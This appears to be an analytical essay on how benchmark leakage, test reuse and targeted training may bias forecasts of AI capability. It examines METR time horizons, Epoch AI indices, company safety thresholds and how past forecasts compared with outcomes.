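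Errors in the slope can also come from the estimates of how long tasks take humans. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Over five doublings, the difference would move a forecast by a year. Leakage could have contributed, but Kwa and colleagues suggest another cause. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume someone who knows the code well, and may underestimate a contractor's time most on the easier tasks. That would make the measured horizons of early models too short and the measured growth since then too fast. ErnestScribbler raises a similar concern about METR's tasks, that the people METR timed on the harder ones may have been more skilled. Checking this would require data that METR has not published.

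### From percentage points to months

Studies of leakage and reuse usually report a gap in percentage points, which has to be converted to log-odds before it can be compared with a trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 83.8% on the original DeepSWE tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones:

ln(0.838/0.162) − ln(0.680/0.320) = 1.64 − 0.75 = 0.89

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fall from 75.8% to 62.5% is 0.63 on this scale. The two models' falls differed by only 2.5 percentage points, but Kimi's is about 40% larger on this scale because its original score was closer to 100%.

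The next step is to divide by the rate at which log-odds normally rise. Ideally, the rate would come from the same benchmark over a period when scores were well away from 0 and 100%, but METR's curve can serve as a substitute. Each doubling of a model's horizon on that curve raises its log-odds on any given task by β × ln 2, where β is the steepness of the curve. METR's 80% horizons imply a β of 0.86, which gives 0.60 per doubling. It is reasonable to use the same conversion for all models, because Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β predicted results on held-out tasks better than a separate β for each model on 11 of their 12 measures.

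| Source of the rate | Rise in log-odds per month | Kimi's gap of 0.89 | DeepSeek's gap of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 3.6-month doubling | 0.166 | 5 months | 4 months |
| METR's tasks, 207-day doubling | 0.088 | 10 months | 7 months |
| Record on SWE-bench Verified, six months to February 2026 | 0.058 | 15 months | 11 months |

The last rate is probably too slow, because faulty tasks were limiting the best scores on SWE-bench Verified by then. The first rate is the most relevant to recent models, but it assumes that success on DeepSWE rises about as quickly as success on METR's tasks.

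Each figure is an upper bound on the effect of familiarity at the rate in that row, because the altered tasks are probably no easier than the originals and may be harder. The gap affects a forecast only if the model's score is used to fit the trend line. Forecasters who plot only record scores would leave out a model that trails the leaders, even if its score is inflated.

A bias that is constant in percentage points amounts to more months of progress near the top of the scale, because log-odds stretch that part of it. Raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, or a little over a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. Raising one from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, or four and a half months. Suppose true scores rise from 50% to 90% while reuse adds a steady five points. Measured progress in log-odds is then 25% faster than true progress, so a forecaster who extrapolates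 log-odds has a slope bias, even though the bias in raw points is only a level bias.

A capability index spreads the inflation over many tests. On the index of Ho and colleagues, the best models gain 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so a value 0.1 units too high makes a forecast about two months early. The ten best models on the index were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress.

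The index includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. If a model had exactly four scores, all mid-range and all on benchmarks that respond to capability as WinoGrande does, inflating one of them by 0.89 in log-odds would raise the model's index by about 0.22 units, equivalent to five months of progress. With twenty such benchmarks, the increase would be equivalent to one month. Extra benchmarks dilute the error this way only if their scores are not inflated too, and a developer that practises for one popular test may practise for several.

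### When inflation cancels

Inflation does not bias a forecast if the threshold is inflated by the same amount. Suppose researchers find that models that can carry out a dangerous task score about 75% on a benchmark, and they set the threshold at 75%. If reuse raised those models' scores by b, the threshold and every score on the trend line are too high by b, so the distance between them is correct. If the inflation keeps growing after the researchers set the threshold, the slope error remains. In the earlier example, the forecast would be 4.5 months early instead of 10.5.

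A company could also choose a benchmark score as its threshold for starting safeguards without checking what models with that score can do. Forecasters could then accurately predict when models will reach the threshold, but models would reach it earlier because scores are inflated, and the safeguards could start well before models have the dangerous capability.

Companies rarely publish their thresholds as scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording of companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level includes automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", and Google DeepMind's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Someone has to decide what score corresponds to such a description. The inflation cancels out only if they base that score on models whose scores were inflated by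 the same amount. If they base it on expert judgement about what an attack requires, the full error of b/s remains.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating test results into expected harm. They assume that an attack succeeds only if every phase does, so the chances multiply. If an AI model has a 90% chance of success at each phase of a ten-phase attack, it completes the whole attack about 35% of the time. If inflated test scores put each chance at 95%, the estimate rises to about 60%. The estimated harm is then far too high, but the error in the predicted date does not compound in the same way. The date is too early by the time real progress would take to raise the chance at each phase from 90% to 95%.

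For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold based on the speed of progress. Evaluators would measure the trend before AI contributed much, then check whether a new model breaks from it. Anthropic's similar threshold requires observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI and not to more computing power.

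A level bias has no effect on such a threshold, because it changes neither slope. A slope bias can move the date either way. Write s₁ and s₂ for the true rates before and after the speed-up, and r₁ and r₂ for the inflation that adds to each:

measured speed-up = (s₂ + r₂) / (s₁ + r₁)

If inflation adds a quarter of the old rate of progress to recent scores only, a true speed-up of 1.75 times is measured as 2, and the company declares the threshold crossed too soon. If it adds the same amount in both periods, a true doubling is measured as only 1.8, and progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate to be measured as 2. Steady inflation would therefore delay this alarm, even though it makes the dates in ordinary forecasts too early.

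Cotra concluded on 6 November 2026 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Four days later, the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. An expected rate of progress is a forecast, so slope bias can also affect it in the usual way.

Capability indices cancel out some score inflation. In Ho and colleagues' method, if every model gains the same amount in log-odds on a benchmark, the fit lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaves the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. Inflation can therefore move the index only if it differs between models.

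### Joining an old suite to a new one

Replacing the whole test suite also removes the old inflation if someone runs all the models on the new tasks, but that is often impractical. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it did not rerun any models from before 2023, and it warned that growth rates from the two suites could not be compared over the whole period. It also described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

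Suppose a forecaster uses results from the old test suite for older models and from the new suite for newer ones. If the new suite gives horizons half as long for the same models, the chart drops by one doubling at the switch, and progress seems to stop for a full doubling time. If the switch came in the middle of a two-year trend with evenly spaced models, it alone would make a straight-line fit show a doubling time of 4.6 months instead of the true 3.6. If the new suite gave horizons twice as long, the fit would show 2.9 months.

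Scores might drop on the new suite because reuse had inflated the old ones, or because the new tasks are harder. A forecaster can run some models on both suites to get a conversion factor, but what the factor measures depends on the models. It reflects only the difference in difficulty if the models predate the old suite, but it also includes inflation if developers tuned the models to that suite. If reuse doubled the tuned models' horizons on the old suite, converting with those models will make every later result twice as high as it should be, which restores the inflation that the new suite was meant to remove.

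Ho and colleagues' index repeatedly makes such links through models tested on both older and newer benchmarks. If some models' scores on the older benchmarks are inflated more than others', those models look too capable. Their uninflated scores on a newer benchmark then look low for their apparent ability, so the fit overestimates that benchmark's difficulty and the ability of later models that do well on it. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for the separate reason that few models had scored well on them.

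Combining different sets of tasks can change the slope of a trend line even when no score is inflated. METR's original suite combines single steps that take people up to 30 seconds with projects that take hours, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the boundary between them. When they left out the short tasks, time horizons grew about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than the full suite showed for 2019–2025. Over five doublings, that difference brings a predicted date forward by almost six months. Progress may have sped up, or the longer tasks may separate models more sharply than the short ones do, in which case the line would steepen as models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones.

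The subject matter of the tests can have the same effect. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately pursued gains and programs can easily check answers. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If newer suites contain more programming and mathematics than older ones, a line drawn across them will steepen more than a line for general AI ability.

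### Tests near their limit

As models approach the top of a task suite, the estimate depends on a few long tasks. Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Taken literally, the two figures imply a doubling time of two months, but Cotra did not take the number literally, and the low end of the Opus 4.6 interval is close to the Opus 4.5 estimate.

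Adding more long tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR's larger suite lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. At 3.6 months per doubling, that cuts the upper side of the uncertainty from nearly eight months to a little over four.

Faulty tasks bias the trend the other way. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and a model improves from solving 90% of the rest to 99%. Its overall score rises from 81% to 89.1%. In log-odds, the true gain is 2.40 and the measured gain is 0.65, so progress appears to be about a quarter as fast as it really is. A forecaster who extended that trend would predict a date much too late.

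### Plotting only the records

Even without inflated scores, a forecaster who plots only record-setting models adds some bias. Suppose five companies release equally good models, and their measured scores have independent errors and the same standard error. The highest of the five scores will be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above that model's true level. The average is 0.56 standard errors for two models, 1.54 for ten, and 1.87 for twenty.

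The interval for Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings. If all of that error were independent between models, the best of five would appear 1.1 doublings too high, and the forecast would be nearly four months early. The true effect is smaller, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks, and an error that all the models share doesn't affect which of them looks best. If shared errors made up half the variance, the best of five would appear about 0.76 doublings too high, and the forecast would be a little under three months early. Real differences in ability would reduce this further, since a clearly superior model would set the record even without a favorable error.

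If the number of competitors and the standard error stay constant, this bias raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. If either grows, the line also becomes too steep. An increase from two similar competitors to ten would add almost one standard error of false progress over the period. The standard error also grows as models approach the limit of what the suite can measure, so the luckiest model's score is inflated more at the end of the line than at the beginning.

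Missing models have the opposite effect. METR cautions against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, since it lacks the capacity to test every release. Its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If an untested model would have set the record, the line is too low until a later tested model matches it.

Retesting the model on new tasks would remove most of the luck, because a model that happened to suit one set of tasks is not especially likely to suit the next. The forecaster would have to plot only the second score, since averaging it with the record-setting score would keep half of the luck.

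## Whether the main trend lines survive without exposed tasks

The most direct way to check whether a trend is inflated is to refit it without any task that developers might have seen. Someone who had contributed tasks to METR's suite did this with the data from METR's 2025 paper, keeping only the private tasks. One of the paper's authors replied with several further fits.

### The 32 private tasks

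The author sorted 91 of the 170 tasks by how exposed they were. Only 32 were fully private, 2 were partly private, 22 had a public problem statement, 17 had a public solution and 18 were easy to memorise. The suite also contains very short tasks, which METR developed in-house and kept private, and RE-Bench, a small set of long machine-learning research problems. The table shows how the trend changed when the author left out some of these tasks.

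| Tasks kept | Doubling time | Predicted date for month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All 170 | about 7 months | mid-2029 |
| 32 private tasks, short tasks and RE-Bench | about 8 months | similar, with much wider error bars |
| 32 private tasks only | no stable estimate | early 2026 to mid-2047 (80% interval) |

The program would not run on the private tasks alone because the fitted slope was sometimes negative, meaning that horizons were shrinking. The author overrode the error and used the trend from 2024 and 2025 to get the interval in the last row. That interval contains the original date, but also almost any other date people have proposed.

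The error bars are so wide because the smaller data set has fewer tasks and covers fewer years. The standard error of a fitted slope is

SE = σ / (s√m)

where σ is the typical error in a model's log horizon, s is the standard deviation of the release dates and m is the number of models. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 multiplies σ by √(170/32), or 2.3. The private tasks are also too hard for every model before GPT-4, so without the short tasks the line covers only two of the original six years. That cuts s to a third and triples the error. Together, the two losses multiply the error by 2.3 × 3 = 6.9. The author's calculation keeps m the same, so having fewer models in the shorter period would widen the error bars further.

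The paper's doubling time of 207 days equals 1.76 doublings a year, with a 95% interval of about ±0.34. Multiplying that margin by 6.9 gives 2.3, so if the private tasks alone had produced the same central estimate, the interval would have run from −0.6 to 4.1 doublings a year. Because that range includes zero, the test could have missed inflation even if inflation had accounted for the whole trend. It had almost no chance of detecting a slope bias of 10 or 20%, which would still matter to a forecaster.

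The version with the short tasks and RE-Bench is more informative. Its doubling time is 8 months, or 1.5 doublings a year. That is about 15% slower than the full suite, as we would expect if exposed tasks inflated the trend. If its error bars are roughly 2.3 times as wide as the paper's, the true rate could be anywhere from 60% slower to 30% faster than the published one. The author defends keeping the short tasks, arguing that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would be unlikely to have horizons ten times longer or shorter on another benchmark. That seems reasonable, since the early models' horizons would have to be wrong by a large factor to change a six-year slope much.

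Leaving out public tasks removes most leakage but not adaptive overfitting, because METR's published horizons include the private tasks. Even a precise result would therefore have answered only part of the question.

Running the models more often on the same 32 tasks would not help much, because a model's repeated attempts at a task usually give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were independent, a model would get the same result on every run for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure is 83%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

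More private tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people, and the author said that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. If the error keeps shrinking with the square root of the number of tasks, detecting a slope bias of 25% over a two-year period would take about 900 private tasks. Over a longer period, from GPT-4's release to November 2026, it would take about 270.

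### What happened when METR changed the tasks

METR's revisions of its task suite offer another test. If developers had tuned recent models to the original tasks, those models' time horizons should have fallen when METR added new tasks. GPT-4's horizon should have fallen less, because the model came out two years before METR published its first horizons.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January 2026 revision, in which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The new tasks came from HCAST, the collection that had supplied many of the original ones. They had passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper. METR usually removed or updated a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on it. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

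Recent models' horizons rose, by 55% for GPT-5, 29% for o3, 18% for Claude Opus 4 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Adaptation to the old tasks should have produced the opposite pattern.

Some of those changes came from a switch in the software that METR uses to run its tests. METR ran several models on the old tasks with the new software, so the table can compare the old and new tasks with the software held constant.

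| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | −17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 57 minutes | −3% |
| o3 | 78 minutes | 119 minutes | +53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 270 minutes | 320 minutes | +19% |

The pattern is the same. The horizons of the two older models fell slightly and those of the two newer ones rose, but each horizon is so uncertain that no single change means much.

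This result makes a large amount of adaptive overfitting to the original tasks less likely, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The new suite kept 155 of the old tasks, which make up 68% of it, so worse performance on the added tasks would have less effect on the overall estimate. METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If the new long tasks were easier than their human times suggest, recent models' time horizons could have risen even if their scores on the old tasks were somewhat inflated. GPT-4 is a poor control for this because its horizon depends on tasks that take a few minutes, while Opus 4.5's depends on tasks that take several hours. Because the added tasks came from the same collection, gains from training targeted at the test would also have carried over to them.

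The revision did make progress look faster, as the doubling times show.

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, much of the steepening came from lower horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions. These nearly halved on average, while the estimates for recent models rose by about a quarter. The GPT-4 estimates are also among the least reliable, because they lie in or near the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

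The estimated doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the choice of tasks. Changing the task suite shortened recent doubling times by about a fifth, while moving the start of the trend line from 2019 to 2024 roughly halved them. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, describes the recent pace as about tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 110 days.

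Recent progress also looked slightly too fast because of an error in how METR applied regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing the error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the current pace. The note adds that results become more sensitive to modelling choices such as regularisation as models approach the top of the suite.

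METR needed longer tasks by then because most of those behind its original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months, which is again tenfold growth a year.

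The trend held on much longer new tasks. It should have broken if models had owed most of their recent progress to familiarity with the old tasks, so this is mild evidence against a very large slope bias. It can't rule out a moderate one, because the old suite measured the best models' horizons too imprecisely for a close comparison. If a model's interval is as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, its horizon could be half as long on new tasks without anyone being able to tell.

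### Reanalyses of the same results

Other researchers have kept METR's tasks but used different statistical methods. The trend looks robust in their analyses, but these mostly address errors unrelated to exposure.

METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. They fitted the curve to some groups of tasks and tested it on the rest, where it beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. The improvement was concentrated in six models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of those models' time horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals, while the three methods compared nearly agreed about the strongest models.

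The new method also gives each model an ability score based on its successes and failures across the whole suite. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² of 0.996). The growth that METR plots therefore doesn't depend on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, although the meaning of a few individual horizons does. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth itself, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, which would bend the trend in horizons even if ability kept rising steadily.

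ErnestScribbler examined METR's figures for how long each task takes a human. METR treats these times as exact, although each may come from a few successful attempts or from a guess. When ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the final results, the intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%, while doubling times changed by less than 10%. At the current pace, a 10% change in doubling time would shift a forecast five doublings ahead by less than two months. A systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the slope of the trend line.

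Both reanalyses start from METR's record of which model solved which task. If a model solved a task because its developer had trained on the solution, the task is still recorded as a success, and a better curve or a better estimate of human time doesn't correct that. The reanalyses make it less likely that the trend comes from METR's statistical choices, but they give almost no information about adaptive reuse, test-targeted training or leakage.

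The shape of the trend is less certain than its average slope. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the revised data. The curves predict success rates on past results with nearly identical accuracy but give very different forecasts. This limits what we can learn about inflation from the horizons alone. A slope bias that began in 2024 would bend the line upwards, but so would a real acceleration, and the data can't show how the line bends.

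### How a few tasks can decide a horizon

A handful of results can change a model's horizon, as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet example showed. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could therefore raise its model's horizon a lot by improving on tasks in a narrow range of lengths.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the range. At the steepness of METR's curve, each doubling of a model's horizon raises its log-odds of success by about 0.60 on every task. The expected number of extra successes per doubling is then approximately

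0.60 × Σ p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success on each task and the sum covers the whole suite. Tasks that a model almost always passes or fails add nearly nothing. Suppose 80 tasks are in doubt and p(1 − p) averages 0.15 for them. The sum is 12, so one doubling corresponds to about seven extra successes. If only 20 tasks are in doubt, it corresponds to about two.

In the second case, a developer whose training happened to cover two of those tasks could gain a doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the current pace. The gain might come from leaked solutions, practice on similar tasks or real improvement in a skill both tasks need. METR's January suite was closer to this case for the newest models, since METR said it contained relatively few tasks that those models could not do.

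A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* replies that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend. If so, the trend doesn't depend on the choice of a logistic curve, but it could still depend on the choice of tasks, because every curve is fitted to results from the same tasks.

The argument is strongest against individual horizon estimates. A few tasks could distort the slope over several years only if developers gained an unfair advantage on a new set of tasks each time the horizon rose, and a larger advantage each time. That could happen if companies train increasingly hard on long programming tasks, but luck on two tasks would not distort the slope.

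METR also replies that it found similar exponential trends in other subjects, although the horizons themselves differed. A critic writing on Transformer, a site that covers AI, answers that these comparisons share the same errors, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are similarly unlike real work, and the leading companies are "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". The critic gives no measurements for the last claim, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice and showed that such training can inflate progress on more than one benchmark. Agreement between popular benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

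### Where progress sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2. Developers had probably not trained for the kind of test in WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for machine-learning problems without outside tools.

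To look for an acceleration, the researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each trend to the early models, predicted the results of later ones, then added the next model and repeated. Their main test was the error in predictions up to six months ahead, so a flexible curve gained no advantage from merely matching past results.

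On the first three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and was then about two to three times as steep as the other line. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study's evidence that progress sped up is stronger than its evidence for how much.

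The result also held when the researchers used only models that set records, only the main numbered releases of three companies, or daily versions of the record. One daily version filled in the gaps between records so that companies could not appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line made the best predictions. Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. Given that suggestion and the shortage of early data, three explanations are possible, with different consequences for a forecast:

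- Developers trained for the kinds of tests on which progress sped up, so part of the acceleration is inflation.
- Models really improved faster at work that a program can check, but not at other work.
- Progress on WeirdML sped up too, and there was too little early data to show it.

The lack of early data may be enough to explain the WeirdML result. A change in slope can be detected only if the earlier slope is well known, and halving the period covered doubles the error in the estimated slope, even with the same number of models. WeirdML is therefore only weak evidence against the acceleration seen elsewhere.

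The timing of the acceleration is evidence against adaptive overfitting as its main cause. Overfitting from benchmark reuse should build up gradually as developers see more scores. A change in training much better explains a sudden jump that coincides with a new type of model. Epoch lists several changes that arrived within a few months, including more computation for each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

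Test-targeted training is harder to rule out, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. The same training could make a model better both at programming and at the format of programming tests. If reasoning models had become better at all programming, their progress on WeirdML, which tests writing code, should have sped up too. It did not, which is some evidence that training improved their handling of the format. But WeirdML allows only five attempts and no tools, and working within those limits is a real skill that a model could lack without its other scores being inflated.

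Results from late 2026 support the view that the gains are real but narrow. METR's November revision included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, as Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

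These results show how good the models were at one time, but a forecaster also needs to know how quickly they are improving. A model could be weak at judgement while improving at it just as fast as at programming. In Naam's comparison of rates, the length of real research task that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implied. That comparison covers only a few months at one company, but evidence of this kind could show whether the acceleration extends to messier work.

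There is also evidence of a real cause for faster progress in 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI doing research. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR's estimate is not fully independent of the public benchmarks, because the doubling is partly a doubling of progress on Epoch's capability index.

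The acceleration most likely comes mainly from a real but narrow gain in capability, though test-targeted training contributed an unknown amount. The recent trend is therefore a better guide than the slower trend since 2019 when a threshold is defined by long software tasks that a program can check. Neither trend has been shown to apply to thresholds that depend on judgement. The choice of trend matters more than most of the inflation that researchers have measured. A threshold five doublings away is 18 months off at the current pace and 34 months off at the pace in METR's 2025 paper.

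## How past forecasts compare with what happened

If inflated scores make forecasts too early, AI should reach real-world capabilities later than forecasters predicted. But most of the forecasts we can check so far predicted benchmark scores. Those forecasts can't reveal the bias, because any inflation affects the outcome as well as the forecast.

Suppose true ability rises by s units a month, inflation adds another r, and today's scores already contain inflation of b. A forecaster extends the measured line h months ahead, but over those months the two rates turn out to be s′ and r′. The predicted score is then too high by

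h × [(s + r) − (s′ + r′)]

The existing inflation b has dropped out, and if neither rate changes, the forecast is exactly right however large r is. As a forecast of true ability, though, the same number is too high by

b + r·h + (s − s′)·h

Inflation contributes b + r·h. If real progress sped up, the remaining term is negative and can cancel out the inflation. We can therefore detect the bias from a forecast of a real-world capability only if we know whether real progress changed speed. The forecaster must also have correctly judged which score corresponds to the capability.

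### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress. The last column of the table compares the actual gain with the predicted gain, in log-odds for percentages and raw points for RE-Bench. Gains are measured from the higher starting scores that OpenAI's o3 set as the survey opened.

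| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

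The forecasters overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. Some of them had predicted a high score there because developers optimise their models for that benchmark, and some developers' staff have the job of raising the score. That is a good reason to forecast a higher score, but it should lower a forecast of programming ability, because any given score then indicates less ability.

The score rose only half as far as predicted, but developers may still have been optimising for it. Epoch AI found the result puzzling and doubted that faulty questions were holding scores down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10% and models had between them solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the problems, which suggests a ceiling near 84% for a model without inside knowledge. Leaked fixes could explain how models solved some of the faulty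 problems. The forecasters may therefore have been right that developers would optimise for the benchmark but overestimated how far the score could rise.

Cybench forecasters tended to say that the tasks were hard rather than extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores might attract scrutiny.

The OSWorld comparison is less reliable, because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

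Trend lines made a similar pattern of errors. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used two steps to predict scores for January 2026:

Elo = c × release date + d

benchmark score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Elo is a chess-style rating, based here on votes in Chatbot Arena. The researchers fitted the straight line to record-setting models and the S-shaped curve σ to all models. They first tried the method on older results from 38 models, using early releases to predict later ones. The method's typical error for record-setting models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these trial forecasts were for only about two months ahead.

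They made separate forecasts for two levels of elicitation, meaning the effort put into the software and instructions around a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one. They predicted that by January 2026 their simple agent would reach about 55% and the best agent 85 to 87%. The record was 80.9%, so their forecast for the best agent was about 4 to 6 points too high. The record doesn't show whether their forecast for the simple agent was right.

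Their other forecasts were too low. They predicted 66% on Cybench with strong elicitation, and the actual score was 82%. On RE-Bench they predicted 0.73 and expected models to reach 1, the score that matches human experts, around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 a year before that date, although on only five of the seven problems. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because nearly all of their data came from before reasoning models. They also noted that developers had put far less effort into Cybench than into SWE-bench Verified. Scores can rise above their trend when developers start working on a benchmark and fall below it once the easy gains run out, regardless of how the underlying ability changes.

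In January 2026, Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The central guess was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. This soon looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, though only four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours for the end of the year.

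If the week-long tasks Faisal reported in November take a person 40 hours, the outcome so far is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the forecast and the outcome are not quite on the same scale.

### Forecasts of real-world outcomes

The 2025 survey included a question about a capability threshold, OpenAI's "High" risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A model qualified if, among other possibilities, it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create such a threat. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "Medium" to "High" during 2025, and it did. This alone isn't a clear mistake, because events with a 30% chance happen often. But many forecasters had argued that models would not give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2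 did. The rating is only partly a real-world outcome, because OpenAI sets it itself, based on tests.

Forecasters underestimated revenue by much more. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. If revenue grew at a steady rate through the year, it passed $16 billion about five months early. High benchmark scores may help sell a model, but reusing a test can't directly inflate what customers pay. Revenue is a loose measure of capability, since it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly businesses adopt new tools.

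A case closer to dangerous capabilities is OpenAI's goal, set in autumn 2025, of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal.

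That would make the date accurate, but OpenAI chose the goal, worked towards it and judged the result. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents that can do some tasks lasting days, but finish fewer than half of those lasting an afternoon without help, meet the definition of an intern only on a generous reading.

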